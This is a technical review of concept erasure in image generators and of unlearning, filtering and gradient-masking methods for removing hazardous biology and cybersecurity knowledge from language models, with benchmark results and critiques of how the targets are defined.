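Visual resemblance may still matter. Erasing "ukulele" lowered the score for acoustic guitars (0.96 to 0.43) more than for violins (1.00 to 0.76), and guitars look more like ukuleles. The two explanations are hard to separate because Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, which was trained on captioned pictures, so things that look alike tend to have similar encodings. A cleaner test would use objects that look alike but have captions with little in common.

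Neither explanation fits the panthers well, since a lynx looks at least as much like a house cat as a panther does. Bui and colleagues suggest another possibility, that erasure more easily damages objects the model already draws unreliably. They erased concepts one at a time and checked 25 objects, with 500 images of each. The damage was mostly limited to closely related objects. Erasing "English springer", for example, affected other dogs but not trucks. The exceptions were oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells), which got worse whichever concept was erased, even "Taylor Swift". The original model had drawn both correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. Panthers were also the least reliable of the three wild cats before erasure, though at 0.84 they were much more reliable than oboes.

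### A tree of objects and attributes

EraseBench relies on a short list of related concepts for each target. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces SEE, a benchmark that arranges 79 everyday objects in a tree under 11 supertypes, such as "vehicle" and "food". Each object branches into versions with a size, a colour, a material or a combination of these, such as "small red wooden car". Each attribute has three options, so there are 64 prompts per object, including the object alone, and 5,056 in all.

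The tree determines what an erasure should remove and what it should keep. The *erase set* is the target category and everything below it, and the *preserve set* is everything else. For example, erasing "car" should remove red cars but keep buses, while erasing "vehicle" should remove both.

Saha and colleagues tested six methods, including ESD, on Stable Diffusion. The table shows the results measured with CLIP. Three models that answer questions about pictures gave similar overall results for the erase and preserve sets.

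| Images that show the concept tested (%) | Before | After (range over six methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Erase set | 92.7 | 23.1–34.4 |
| Preserve set | 92.2 | 53.3–66.9 |
| "Vehicle" erased, prompts for its subtypes | 95.7 | 91.6–95.4 |
| "Food" erased, prompts for its subtypes | 94.3 | 87.9–93.8 |
| "Kitchen" erased, prompts for its subtypes | 94.5 | 58.9–66.1 |

Erasing a supertype barely affected its subtypes. The methods stopped the model from drawing food when the prompt used the word "food", but it still drew a pizza when asked for a large pizza. For seven of the 11 supertypes, every method left at least 80 per cent of the images recognisable. One likely reason is that captions usually use words like "car" or "pizza" and seldom "vehicle" or "food", so the model could learn to draw cars and pizzas without relying on the general word. The result resembles absorption in sparse autoencoders,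 where switching off a general latent leaves some subtypes in place.

The biggest drops were in the "kitchen" and "indoor" categories, which name places rather than kinds of object. A fork is found in a kitchen but is not a type of kitchen, so it is debatable whether erasing "kitchen" should remove forks.

Adding adjectives also got around the erasure. In one example, all the methods suppressed "bird", but the models still drew a red bird. In general, the more attributes separated a prompt from the target, the more likely the target was to reappear. Among the concepts that were meant to be preserved, those close to the target were damaged most. After "blue couch" was erased, for example, the models could no longer draw a blue chair.

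Attributes could also end up on the wrong object. Given a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird, a model with "bench" erased generated a wooden bird. Across such prompts, the attribute appeared on the other object in 35 per cent of images before erasure and in 52 to 61 per cent afterwards.

The low preserve-set scores are hard to reconcile with EraseBench, where houses were unaffected, and with the local damage that Bui and colleagues found. SEE's prompts may partly explain the difference. Most of them contain attributes, so a prompt for an unrelated object can share several words with the target.

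Finer labels helped, depending on how the developer applied them. When Saha and colleagues erased "couch" and all 63 of its attribute combinations at once, the models still drew couches. Erasing the combinations one after another worked much better, but that comparison measured only how much of the target survived, and the extra rounds could have done more harm elsewhere. In EraseBench, erasing a concept together with its paraphrases left fewer visible flaws in pictures of similar concepts than erasing it alone (78.3 against 71.9, where a higher score means fewer flaws).

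### Choosing what the model draws instead

The objective above also requires a replacement for the target concept. Bui and colleagues tried seven replacements for each of five targets. For "English springer", a breed of spaniel, they used a synonym, two related breeds, the general word "dog", two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt.

The synonym did the least damage to other concepts, but it also erased the least, because the model kept drawing much the same dog. Unrelated replacements did about as much damage as the empty prompt. The best compromise was a closely related category, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck", plausibly because replacing one spaniel with another requires a smaller change to the network than replacing a spaniel with no particular object.

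Adaptive Guided Erasure searches for a replacement during training. It looks for a blend of words whose pictures differ from the target's, which rules out synonyms, but are strongly disturbed by the retraining, which favours close relatives. When the method erased five of ten object classes at once, the classifier listed the right class among its top five guesses for 95.6 per cent of images of the other five classes, compared with 97.6 per cent before erasure and 56.1 per cent after ESD. But the ten classes are dissimilar things like churches, golf balls and parachutes, so this test is weak evidence about the effect on a target's nearest neighbours.

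Someone still has to decide which related categories are acceptable replacements. Replacing one spaniel with another doesn't help someone who wants to remove all spaniels. In *Differential Vector Erasure*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) usually choose the supertype, so "banana" becomes "fruit" and "goose" becomes "bird". They warn against replacing "dog" with "pet", because a model asked for a pet will probably draw a dog.

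Their method works on FLUX, a newer kind of generator that moves from noise to picture along fairly straight paths, and it needs no retraining. At each step it computes the direction

Δ = v(replacement) − v(target),

where v is the movement the model would make for that prompt. If the picture is moving clearly against Δ, and so towards the target, the method pushes it back along Δ. Otherwise it does nothing, which protects unrelated prompts.

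On 12 objects, this cut the share of images with a recognisable target from 88.3 to 3.3 per cent, while other objects were still recognisable in 86.3 per cent. ESD, adapted to FLUX, left the target recognisable in 26.3 per cent. When a language model chose the replacements, it often picked something closer to the target, and the target was recognisable in 6.7 per cent of images rather than 3.3. French horns remained in one of 20 images when the replacement was "instrument" and in five when it was "brass instrument". The samples are small, but the results fit the trade-off that Bui and colleagues found.

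A developer can also list related categories to protect. When erasing "cat", Amara and colleagues added tigers, panthers and other similar animals to the retain set, the concepts the model should keep. This partly restored the model's ability to generate those animals, but cats began to reappear as the list grew.

### Erasing many concepts under one supertype

Erasing many concepts separately takes more storage, and damage to the model accumulates. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, show that erasing 30 celebrities with any of several methods left the model unable to draw an ordinary person properly.

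Their method, SuPLoRA, first sorts the targets into groups. CLIP measures how similar they are, a clustering algorithm groups them, and GPT-4o names a supertype for each group. Jays, macaws and bald eagles come under "bird", and all the celebrities under "person". Each group then shares one small add-on to the network's weights:

output = Wh + ABh

In this formula, h is the encoding of the prompt, W is an original table of weights, and A and B are two small tables. Tu and colleagues first fix B so that Bh is close to zero for descriptions of the supertype. The add-on then hardly changes the response to "bird", whatever values A takes. Training adjusts only A, so that the network stops attending to the parts of the picture where a target would appear. SuPLoRA protects a label using algebra similar to what LEACE uses to delete one.

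One experiment erased 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four terms for sexual content together, and compared the result with MACE, an earlier method for erasing many concepts.

| | MACE | SuPLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Erased objects still recognisable (%) | 9.2 | 4.2 |
| Erased celebrities still recognisable (%) | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Other objects recognisable (%) | 50.6 | 65.0 |
| Other celebrities recognisable (%) | 78.5 | 83.4 |
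| Storage (MB) | 198 | 154 |

SuPLoRA preserved more, but a third of the images of other objects were still unrecognisable. The original model, by contrast, had drawn the chosen objects correctly about 97 per cent of the time.

The hierarchy mainly saves space. Giving every concept its own add-on raised the add-ons' total size from 7.1 to 28.5 MB and made little difference to erasure or preservation. Shielding the supertype also contributed little beyond the benefit of letting training change less. The score for how well pictures of supertypes match their prompts was 25.19 with an ordinary add-on, 26.08 with B fixed at random values, and 26.21 with B designed around the supertype.

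The approach assumes that the targets share supertypes, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that it may work less well when they don't. In their test, eight of the 30 objects were each the only one in their group. The groups come from CLIP and GPT-4o, whose categories may differ from the generator's. "Dog" and "cat" are separate groups alongside "mammal", which contains killer whales and giant pandas, so shielding "mammal" doesn't necessarily shield dogs.

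It also assumes that protecting a general word protects the things it covers. In SEE, erasing "vehicle" left cars almost intact, so protecting "vehicle" might protect them just as weakly. Hummingbirds and toucans were among the 100 objects that SuPLoRA was supposed to keep, but the published average combines them with objects such as pineapples and pool tables, so it doesn't show how well the birds were preserved.

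## Unlearning hazardous subjects after training

Judging whether a fact about viruses is hazardous takes expertise, and experts may disagree. Most research on unlearning hazardous subjects uses the definition in one benchmark from 2024.

### Who drew the line

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) defines hazardous knowledge with 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

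Li and colleagues started from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would take and where a language model might help. They sorted knowledge into three levels. Green is general knowledge that a model should keep, such as what mitochondria do. Yellow is more sensitive and includes expert-level virology. Red is directly dangerous, such as instructions for making smallpox. The questions cover only yellow knowledge, because a public test of red knowledge would help attackers. Li and colleagues expect a model that loses yellow knowledge to lose much of the red too, because the yellow consists of precursors, neighbours and components of the red.

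Experts then threw out any question they considered too sensitive, and outside lawyers helped check the rest against US export rules. The remaining questions are therefore hazardous enough to appear in a threat model but harmless enough to publish. By design, the test leaves out the knowledge that most people would want removed. Li and colleagues do report that models with lower scores are less capable of helping with malicious use, which supports using the test as a proxy.

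Several of these choices could have been made differently. Li and colleagues mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols. They included research on viral vectors, which gene therapy depends on, because they thought the public would gain little from wide access to it. They measured knowledge of chemistry but did not try to unlearn it because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model. The definition has also changed. The first release, announced in the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, had 4,157 questions.

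A score on the biology questions reflects more than knowledge of biology. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, found that the longest option was correct in 42 per cent of them. A small Gemma model answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options, and for 39 of those it still did so when the question was removed.

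### From questions to texts

The questions are used only for testing, and a collection of texts determines what the unlearning methods remove. For biology, Li and colleagues used the research papers from which the experts had written the questions. For cybersecurity, they collected passages from GitHub, a site for sharing program code. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the search used phrases such as "network sniffing". Li and colleagues also assembled harmless texts from each field, using papers on general biology and passages found with phrases such as "data structures".

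Labeling whole papers as hazardous is coarse. One of the forget texts describes how researchers use modified adenoviruses to deliver vaccines against measles, rabies and malaria. Training treats everything in it as hazardous, including the list of diseases.

### How RMU uses the two collections

Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU). It retrains a few early layers of the model so that hazardous text produces a useless representation. Let h(t) be the original model's representation of token t at a chosen layer, and h′(t) the retrained model's. Training minimises

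average over forget texts of ‖h′(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over retain texts of ‖h′(t) − h(t)‖²

Here u is a random direction chosen once at the start, c sets how far to push along it, and α sets the weight given to the retain texts. The first term pushes the representation of every token in a forget text towards the same meaningless point, which later layers process poorly. The second term keeps the representations of retain texts as they were.

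This formula has no term for hazard. In a virology paper, the word "the" gets the same target as the name of a pathogen, while in a retain text the retain term protects it. To satisfy both terms, the network has to detect which of the two collections a passage resembles, and it can use any difference between them to do so.

The choice of retain texts therefore matters. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology texts for this purpose, but they used Wikipedia articles from Wikitext instead because RMU worked better when the retain and forget texts were clearly different. They explain that if the two were too similar, the model could relearn what RMU was meant to remove.

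On Zephyr-7B, an open language model, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0 to 28.2 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent. Average accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school, college and professional subjects, fell from 58.1 to 57.1 per cent. Accuracy fell sharply in the two MMLU subjects closest to the targets, virology and computer security, but held up well in college biology and college computer science. RMU had suppressed knowledge of virology roughly as a whole, including introductory material that it should have left intact.

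Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU cannot identify exactly which knowledge to keep when its retain texts are Wikipedia articles. They suggest that developers could serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists.

### Choosing latents by contrast

Sparse autoencoders seem to offer more precision, because a person can inspect each latent before switching it off. Farrell and colleagues were the first to try them on WMDP. Their selection rule has three steps:

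1. Measure how often each latent is active on the forget texts and on the retain texts.
2. Discard any latent that is active on more than a set share of the retain tokens, such as 1 per cent.
3. Rank the rest by how often they are active on the forget texts, and keep the top few.

Whenever a chosen latent becomes active, they *clamp* it, fixing its activation at a set value. Clamping to zero, the usual ablation, did not work. In one test, they clamped a latent while the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. At zero, the model still gave the right answer with over 99 per cent probability, and it switched to a wrong answer only at about −20. The latent's highest natural activation was about 11, so clamping it to −20 removes what the latent had added and then pushes the representation far in the opposite direction.

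Farrell and colleagues contrasted the forget texts with Wikitext. So did *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used latents to guide changes to the model's weights. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) applied nearly the same rule but used harmless biology as the contrast. It mistakenly says that Farrell and colleagues did this too, so even researchers who build on one another's work can overlook the difference.

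An invented example shows the effect of the difference. The figures are the percentage of tokens on which each latent is active. The rule discards latents that are active on more than 1 per cent of tokens in the contrast texts, then keeps the top two of those left.

| Latent active on | Forget texts | Encyclopedia | Harmless biology | Chosen against encyclopedia | Chosen against harmless biology |
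|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 30 | 30 | 30 | No | No |
| Laboratory terms | 10 | 0.5 | 9 | Yes | No |
| Viruses | 6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | No | Yes |

"Hazardous" means "typical of biomedical papers" when the contrast texts come from an encyclopedia, and "typical of virology papers" when they come from harmless biology. Both versions select the general virus latent, which is as active on vaccine research as on anything dangerous. The latent for biological weapons matches the intended concept best, but it ranks last because it is rare. Separating hazardous from harmless virology would require adding harmless virology to the contrast texts and removing papers such as the one on vaccine delivery from the forget set.

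The latents in real studies fit this picture. The latent in the bat experiment responds to evolution, natural selection, mutation and fitness, which are taught in school biology. In one comparison, Wang, Li and colleagues clamped a latent for cyber threats and cybersecurity issues, which concern defenders as much as attackers.

Encyclopedia text remains a common contrast. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a paper from November, still pairs the WMDP forget texts with Wikitext.

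### Damage to ordinary biology

If contrasting hazardous text with encyclopedia text selects biology in general, removing what it selects should lower accuracy on ordinary biology questions. The early SAE studies could hardly detect this, because they tested for side effects in other subjects. Farrell and colleagues say they chose MMLU subjects unrelated to biology and dropped those the model was bad at. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, used the same four subjects when removing hazardous biology. When they removed cybersecurity knowledge, they replaced computer science, the subject most likely to suffer, with biology.

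| Study | Knowledge removed | Contrast texts | Subjects counted as side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues | Biology | Encyclopedia | School US history, school geography, college computer science, human ageing |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Biology | Encyclopedia | School history, school geography, college computer science, human ageing |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Cybersecurity | Encyclopedia | History, geography, human ageing, biology |
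| Khoriaty and colleagues | Biology | Harmless biology | School history, school geography, college computer science, human ageing (a footnote adds college biology) |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Cybersecurity | Encyclopedia | All of MMLU, plus tests of truthfulness and mathematics |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Biology | Harmless biology | School and college biology, and all of MMLU |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Cybersecurity | Harmless computing texts | School and college computer science, and all of MMLU |

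Ashuach and colleagues ran the most informative test, on their method CRISP. CRISP picks latents that are active more often and more strongly on the forget texts than on harmless texts from the same field. It then fine-tunes the model to suppress these latents on the forget texts while keeping the representations of the harmless texts close to the original. They compared CRISP with RMU and with ELM, which trains the model to respond to the target subject as if it were a harmless one.

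| Accuracy (%) | WMDP biology | School and college biology | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 |
| ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 |
| RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 |
| CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 |
| ELM | 27.8 | 40.5 | 35.8 |
| RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 |

RMU lowered the Llama model's score by 9 points in ordinary biology but by less than 2 on MMLU as a whole, so a developer who looked only at the overall figure would have missed most of the damage. CRISP lowered the ordinary biology score by 2.7 points. The differences were smaller for cybersecurity. On Llama, CRISP lowered the score in school and college computer science by one point, and RMU raised it by one.

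The comparison does not show that CRISP's contrast set produces this advantage. Ashuach and colleagues describe RMU and ELM as also preserving the model's behaviour on the retain texts, which in their set-up are harmless biology. The advantage may instead come from CRISP changing a few latents, while RMU changes the whole representation. None of these studies tested the contrast set's effect separately by keeping one method fixed, changing only the contrast texts, and reporting biology and virology separately.

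School and college biology are also some way from the target. Ashuach and colleagues point out that unlearning can ruin a model's answer to a harmless question about how the immune system responds to viruses, but their exam subjects barely test this. They also asked the models to write about general topics, such as genetics, and topics close to the target, such as infection. The Llama model's fluency, scored from 0 to 2, fell from 1.24 to 0.77 after CRISP and to 0.56 after RMU.

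### Deciding when to intervene

Farrell and colleagues also tested whether it matters which latents they clamp. They still used the chosen latents to determine when to intervene, but clamped randomly selected latents instead. This made unlearning much weaker in the newer of two Gemma models. It worked about as well in the older one, so the chosen latents there served mainly to detect when to intervene. Later methods build on this by separating detection from intervention.

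Khoriaty and colleagues' best version, an example of conditional clamping, acts on a single latent that an automated label associates with refusing requests. If any of ten selected latents exceeds a threshold, they set the refusal latent to a large negative value. Accuracy on WMDP biology fell from 58.6 to 27.2 per cent, compared with 31.5 for RMU, but accuracy on the side-effect subjects fell from 57.1 to 53.5, whereas RMU left it intact. They combine the two results in one score:

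score = share of useful knowledge kept × (1 − share of hazardous knowledge kept),

where both shares count only accuracy above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Conditional clamping scored 0.82 and RMU 0.81. Khoriaty and colleagues warn that even this small lead may be inflated. They had trained RMU against Wikitext, which may have taught it to treat all biology as dangerous, while their own latents had the benefit of a contrast with harmless biology.

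Muhamed and colleagues' method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, decides once per prompt whether to intervene. It computes the share of tokens on which at least one selected latent is active and intervenes only if that share is higher than in 95 per cent of Wikitext passages. On questions that the original model always answered correctly, accuracy fell to 29.6 per cent, compared with 50.0 for RMU and 59.2 for Farrell and colleagues' method, while accuracy on the side-effect subjects was 99.3 per cent. The method seems to distinguish virology from history and geography very well. But its threshold comes from encyclopedia text, so an ordinary biology question could easily exceed it, and the published test for biology would not show this.

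Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, go furthest in this direction. Their method, ARIA, leaves the model unchanged and trains a linear classifier on SAE latents to recognise when a response is entering the subject to be forgotten. ARIA then replaces the response with "I don't know". They prove that if this replacement reveals nothing, the method's failures depend only on the classifier. Leakage is then limited by how often the classifier misses a hazardous case, and damage by how often it raises a false alarm. Training the classifier therefore also defines what the method treats as hazardous.

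ARIA reduced accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity to zero in two small models and lowered their MMLU scores by 0.5 and 1.4 points. The zero is less impressive than it looks, because "I don't know" never counts as correct, while a model that has lost the knowledge and guesses will still score about 25 per cent. The two models also knew little of the subject before unlearning, when they scored only 33 and 32 per cent.

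Li, Duan and colleagues traced several false alarms to individual latents and found that some of these latents responded to style. One was active on confident openings such as "The correct answer is", which are common in the responses to the cybersecurity questions, and it helped block a harmless answer about the arithmetic expression 4 + 3 % 2. The classifier had learned a difference between the two sets of examples that nobody intended as part of the definition, just as a "number" direction fitted only to financial text becomes a money direction.

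### Incomplete and rewritten forget sets

Forget texts can also be incomplete or badly worded. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, altered the WMDP biology texts in one of three ways before applying RMU to Zephyr-7B. They hid 30 per cent of the tokens at random, had a language model rewrite the texts, or had it rewrite them with a hidden watermark.

| Forget texts | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) |
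|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.9 | 58.1 |
| Original texts | 32.3 | 56.9 |
| 30 per cent hidden | 33.8 | 56.3 |
| Rewritten | 31.4 | 56.8 |
| Rewritten with a watermark (two methods) | 31.3 and 32.2 | 56.9 and 56.8 |

None of this made much difference, though unlearning weakened when they hid more than 30 per cent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues then asked whether the models had lost the same knowledge. They compared the set of questions that each model got wrong with the corresponding set for the model trained on the original texts:

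overlap = questions both models get wrong / questions at least one model gets wrong

Every version had an overlap of more than 93 per cent.

Some overlap would occur anyway. Two models that each got a random 68 per cent of the questions wrong would have an overlap of about 52 per cent. A fairer baseline assumes that both models keep the errors of the original, which got 36 per cent wrong, and then each get a random half of the other questions wrong. That gives an overlap of about 62 per cent. The observed overlap is far above both figures, so the models did fail on the same questions.

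The overlap could mean that hazardous biology has a core that the model holds together, so that any reasonable sample of texts removes all of it. That would differ sharply from the invented authors, where deleting some facts about a person left the others about as intact as facts about strangers. A simpler explanation is that both models favour one answer letter. Farrell and colleagues found that a Gemma model treated with RMU answered "A" on 62 per cent of questions, up from 25 per cent. Two models that always answered "A" would overlap perfectly, whatever knowledge each had lost. Nobody has reported whether Zephyr also favours one letter after treatment, but shuffling the answer options would show whether it does.

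Even if the overlap does reflect lost knowledge, the experiment changed only the wording of the forget texts, not their subject. Rewriting kept about 95 per cent of the important terms, and hiding tokens kept 89 per cent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also found that RMU worked about as well when they gave it only those terms. They describe the terms as relevant to biosecurity, but they had asked a language model to pick every word related to chemistry, biology or disease. Words like "measles" and "vaccine" were therefore enough to identify the target. Since the retain texts were again Wikitext, the common core is most likely the vocabulary of biomedical papers, which is much broader than what the experts who wrote the questions had in mind.

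Researchers could better test whether the model represents the subject as a single category by unlearning only the papers on viral vectors in one copy and only those on the history of biological weapons in another, then comparing which questions each copy fails. If both copies failed questions across the whole subject but still answered ordinary virology questions correctly, the experts' category would have some counterpart inside the model.

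## Filtering and isolating hazardous subjects during training

A developer can also apply the label before training, by leaving hazardous texts out of the data. This avoids having to find the knowledge inside a finished network, but someone still has to decide which texts to leave out. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of deciding. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to keep knowledge of biology out of them, as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject.

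### Weak and strict filters

The labels came from Wikipedia's own classifier, which scores each article on 64 topics. Shilov and colleagues labelled each article with its highest-scoring topic. Biology made up 3.7 per cent of the text. Their *weak filter* dropped only the biology articles. Their *strict filter* also dropped medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, the topics most likely to contain some biology. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models processed more of the remaining text.

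Shilov and colleagues plot each model's final loss on test articles and also convert that loss into training compute. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.

| Compute saved by an unfiltered model (%) | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | Culture, geography, history and society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
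| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |

After weak filtering, the model predicted biology only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 5 per cent of the compute. The negative figures mean that the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general subjects, because more of their training was on those subjects.

The only difference between the two filters is that the strict one lists three more topics. Adding them hardly changed the result for biology, but the neighbouring subjects lost two-thirds of their effective training. Whether that counts as damage depends on whether those subjects are considered part of biology. For example, an article on a disease-causing bacterium may score higher for medicine than for biology, in which case the weak filter keeps it and the strict filter drops it. Even the weak filter made the model somewhat worse at the neighbouring subjects, because biology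 articles also help a model predict medical ones.

The strict filter removed slightly more than the weak one. When Shilov and colleagues trained the models on biology again, the weakly filtered model took 325 steps to catch up with the unfiltered model, and the strictly filtered one took 350. A model treated with RMU after training took only 50 steps, so knowledge removed by filtering is much harder to restore than knowledge removed by RMU.

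Filters for real hazards involve the same choice. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering reduced accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to nearly chance without a notable loss of unrelated knowledge. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier from that project can find 98 per cent of the hazardous texts, but only 44 per cent of the texts it then flags are hazardous, and it discards over 8 per cent of the training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This cut above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by a third.

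### Confining a subject to one part of the network

Another approach keeps the labelled texts in the training data but controls which parameters they change. At each step, the training program uses the gradient from the network's predictions to update its parameters. In *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), the program multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the text's label, where 1 lets the learning signal through and 0 blocks it.

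To remove a subject this way, Cloud and colleagues add extra neurons to some layers and train the model so that labelled text mainly changes those neurons. They then delete the extra neurons and repair the damage by briefly training the model on the texts it should keep.

Shilov and colleagues' successor, *selective gradient masking*, reserves part of the existing network instead. In each layer of the Wikipedia model, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units. Training then treats three groups of text differently:

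| Text | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Whole network | Reserved part only |
| Confidently labelled as something else | All but the reserved part | All but the reserved part |
| Everything else | Whole network | Whole network |

In the Wikipedia experiment, the second group was a random tenth of the non-biology articles. Training on this group makes the rest of the network learn to work without the reserved part. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

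The older method blocks the learning signal as it passes back through the network, which also distorts the changes to earlier layers. Selective gradient masking lets the signal through and discards only the unwanted changes to parameters. The difference was large on Wikipedia, where a model trained with the older method performed about as well as the weakly filtered model had after a fifth of its training.

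On the scale in the table of filters, selective gradient masking scored about 99 per cent for biology, 38 per cent for the neighbouring subjects and 5 per cent for general subjects. The biology figure is an extrapolation, because the smallest model used for the conversion had about 2 per cent of the full compute. Masking removed more biology than the strict filter and did less harm to medicine and chemistry, but it made the model slightly worse at everything else. Restoring biology took 350 steps, as it did after strict filtering.

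### Absorption of unlabelled text

It may seem odd that a method using only the biology labels removed more biology than a filter that also dropped three neighbouring topics. Cloud and colleagues propose an explanation that they call *absorption*, which has three parts:

1. Labelled text creates features in the reserved part that are useful for a broader range of text.
2. Those features also help to predict related text that has no label, which reduces the error on that text.
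3. With less error left to correct, the rest of the network has less reason to learn the same features.

Absorption in gradient routing helps the developer, because deleting the reserved part of the network also removes what the model learned about the hazardous subject from unlabelled texts. It is a different phenomenon from absorption in sparse autoencoders, which leaves gaps when somebody switches off a general latent.

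A model with two numbers shows how it could work. Let a be a weight in the reserved part and b a weight in the rest of the network. Both start at 0. On biology text the model outputs a + b, and the correct output is 1, so the error is e = 1 − a − b. A labelled text raises only a, by a small multiple of e. An unlabelled text raises both a and b by that amount. If a share u of the biology texts has no label and the texts are evenly mixed, b grows u times as fast as a. Training stops changing them when a + b = 1, so

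a = 1/(1 + u) and b = u/(1 + u)

If a fifth of the texts have no label, b ends at one-sixth, and only that much remains after a is deleted. A filter would discard the labelled texts and train b on the unlabelled ones, and with enough of them b would reach 1. Unlabelled text affects a and b equally here, but it may not affect both parts equally in a real network, where the reserved part is much smaller than the rest.

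Two observations support the hypothesis. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with one that gives labelled text a separate module and leaves that module out when predicting unlabelled text. Features in the separate module cannot reduce the error on unlabelled text, and the separate-module method failed unless every example had its label. Shilov and colleagues examined a model trained on English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. With the masks switched off, Spanish text changed the reserved part much more than English text did. But the two languages changed the rest of the network by similar amounts, so the size of the changes cannot fully explain why the rest of the network learned so little Spanish, and their direction probably matters too.

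### Tests with missing labels

The bilingual experiment used children's stories, for which the correct label is beyond dispute. Shilov and colleagues hid the labels of some Spanish stories and measured how much Spanish the model still knew after they deleted the reserved part. For comparison, they trained ordinary models on known amounts of Spanish:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to do equally well / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the masked model's training

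With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, a 64-million-parameter model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000. Leakage, the second number divided by the first, was about 0.007. It was no more than 0.02 with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, though smaller models leaked more. For filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, since the model learns normally from every text that the filter misses.

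The masked model was somewhat worse at English. When 1 per cent of the Spanish lacked labels, its English was about as good as a filtered model's after 80 per cent of training. If a classifier finds every hazardous text, filtering removes about as much knowledge with less damage to the model's other abilities, so the case for masking depends on classifiers missing some of those texts.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method, GRAM, on more realistic subjects. GRAM adds a separate module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer could switch on the virology module for a vetted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. When the labels were complete, switching off a module in an 800-million-parameter GRAM model removed its subject about as well as filtering the training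 data did.

Roland and colleagues then hid half of the labels. After filtering, the model predicted the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85 per cent of its training. With GRAM, the figure fell to 60 per cent, which is a clear improvement but still high. Part of the remaining performance probably reflects general language skill, which helps a model predict a virology paper even if it has learned no virology. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption, but they have not tested that explanation directly.

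All of these tests hid labels at random, but a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as hazardous passages in articles on harmless topics. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question in their summary of the work. The evidence also comes from overlapping teams, since Alex Cloud is an author of all three papers.

### Repairing the labels or extending them

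Because of absorption, what the developer removes depends partly on how the model groups examples. In the Spanish experiment this made up for missing labels, because the unlabelled Spanish stories also belonged to the category being removed. In another experiment, the model's grouping was broader than the label. Cloud and colleagues trained a model to predict the word "California" through a single coordinate of its representations. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Sacramento", but also "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Florida". Deleting the coordinate to remove California would probably affect the model's knowledge of those states too. Cloud and colleagues regard this breadth as an advantage, and it is one for a developer whose examples cover only part of a hazard, but a developer who wanted to remove only California would remove too much.

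Their virology experiment is harder to interpret. They chose 20 tokens, including "virus" and "herpes" but also "DNA", "cell", "gene" and "tumor", and confined what a 700-million-parameter model learned from them to a small region. They deleted the region, repaired the model with general web text, and then trained it on two of the WMDP biology texts to see whether the knowledge came back. The loss on other WMDP biology texts was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, while the loss on general web text was 0.032 higher. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the calculation reduced the increase on the WMDP texts only to 0.171.

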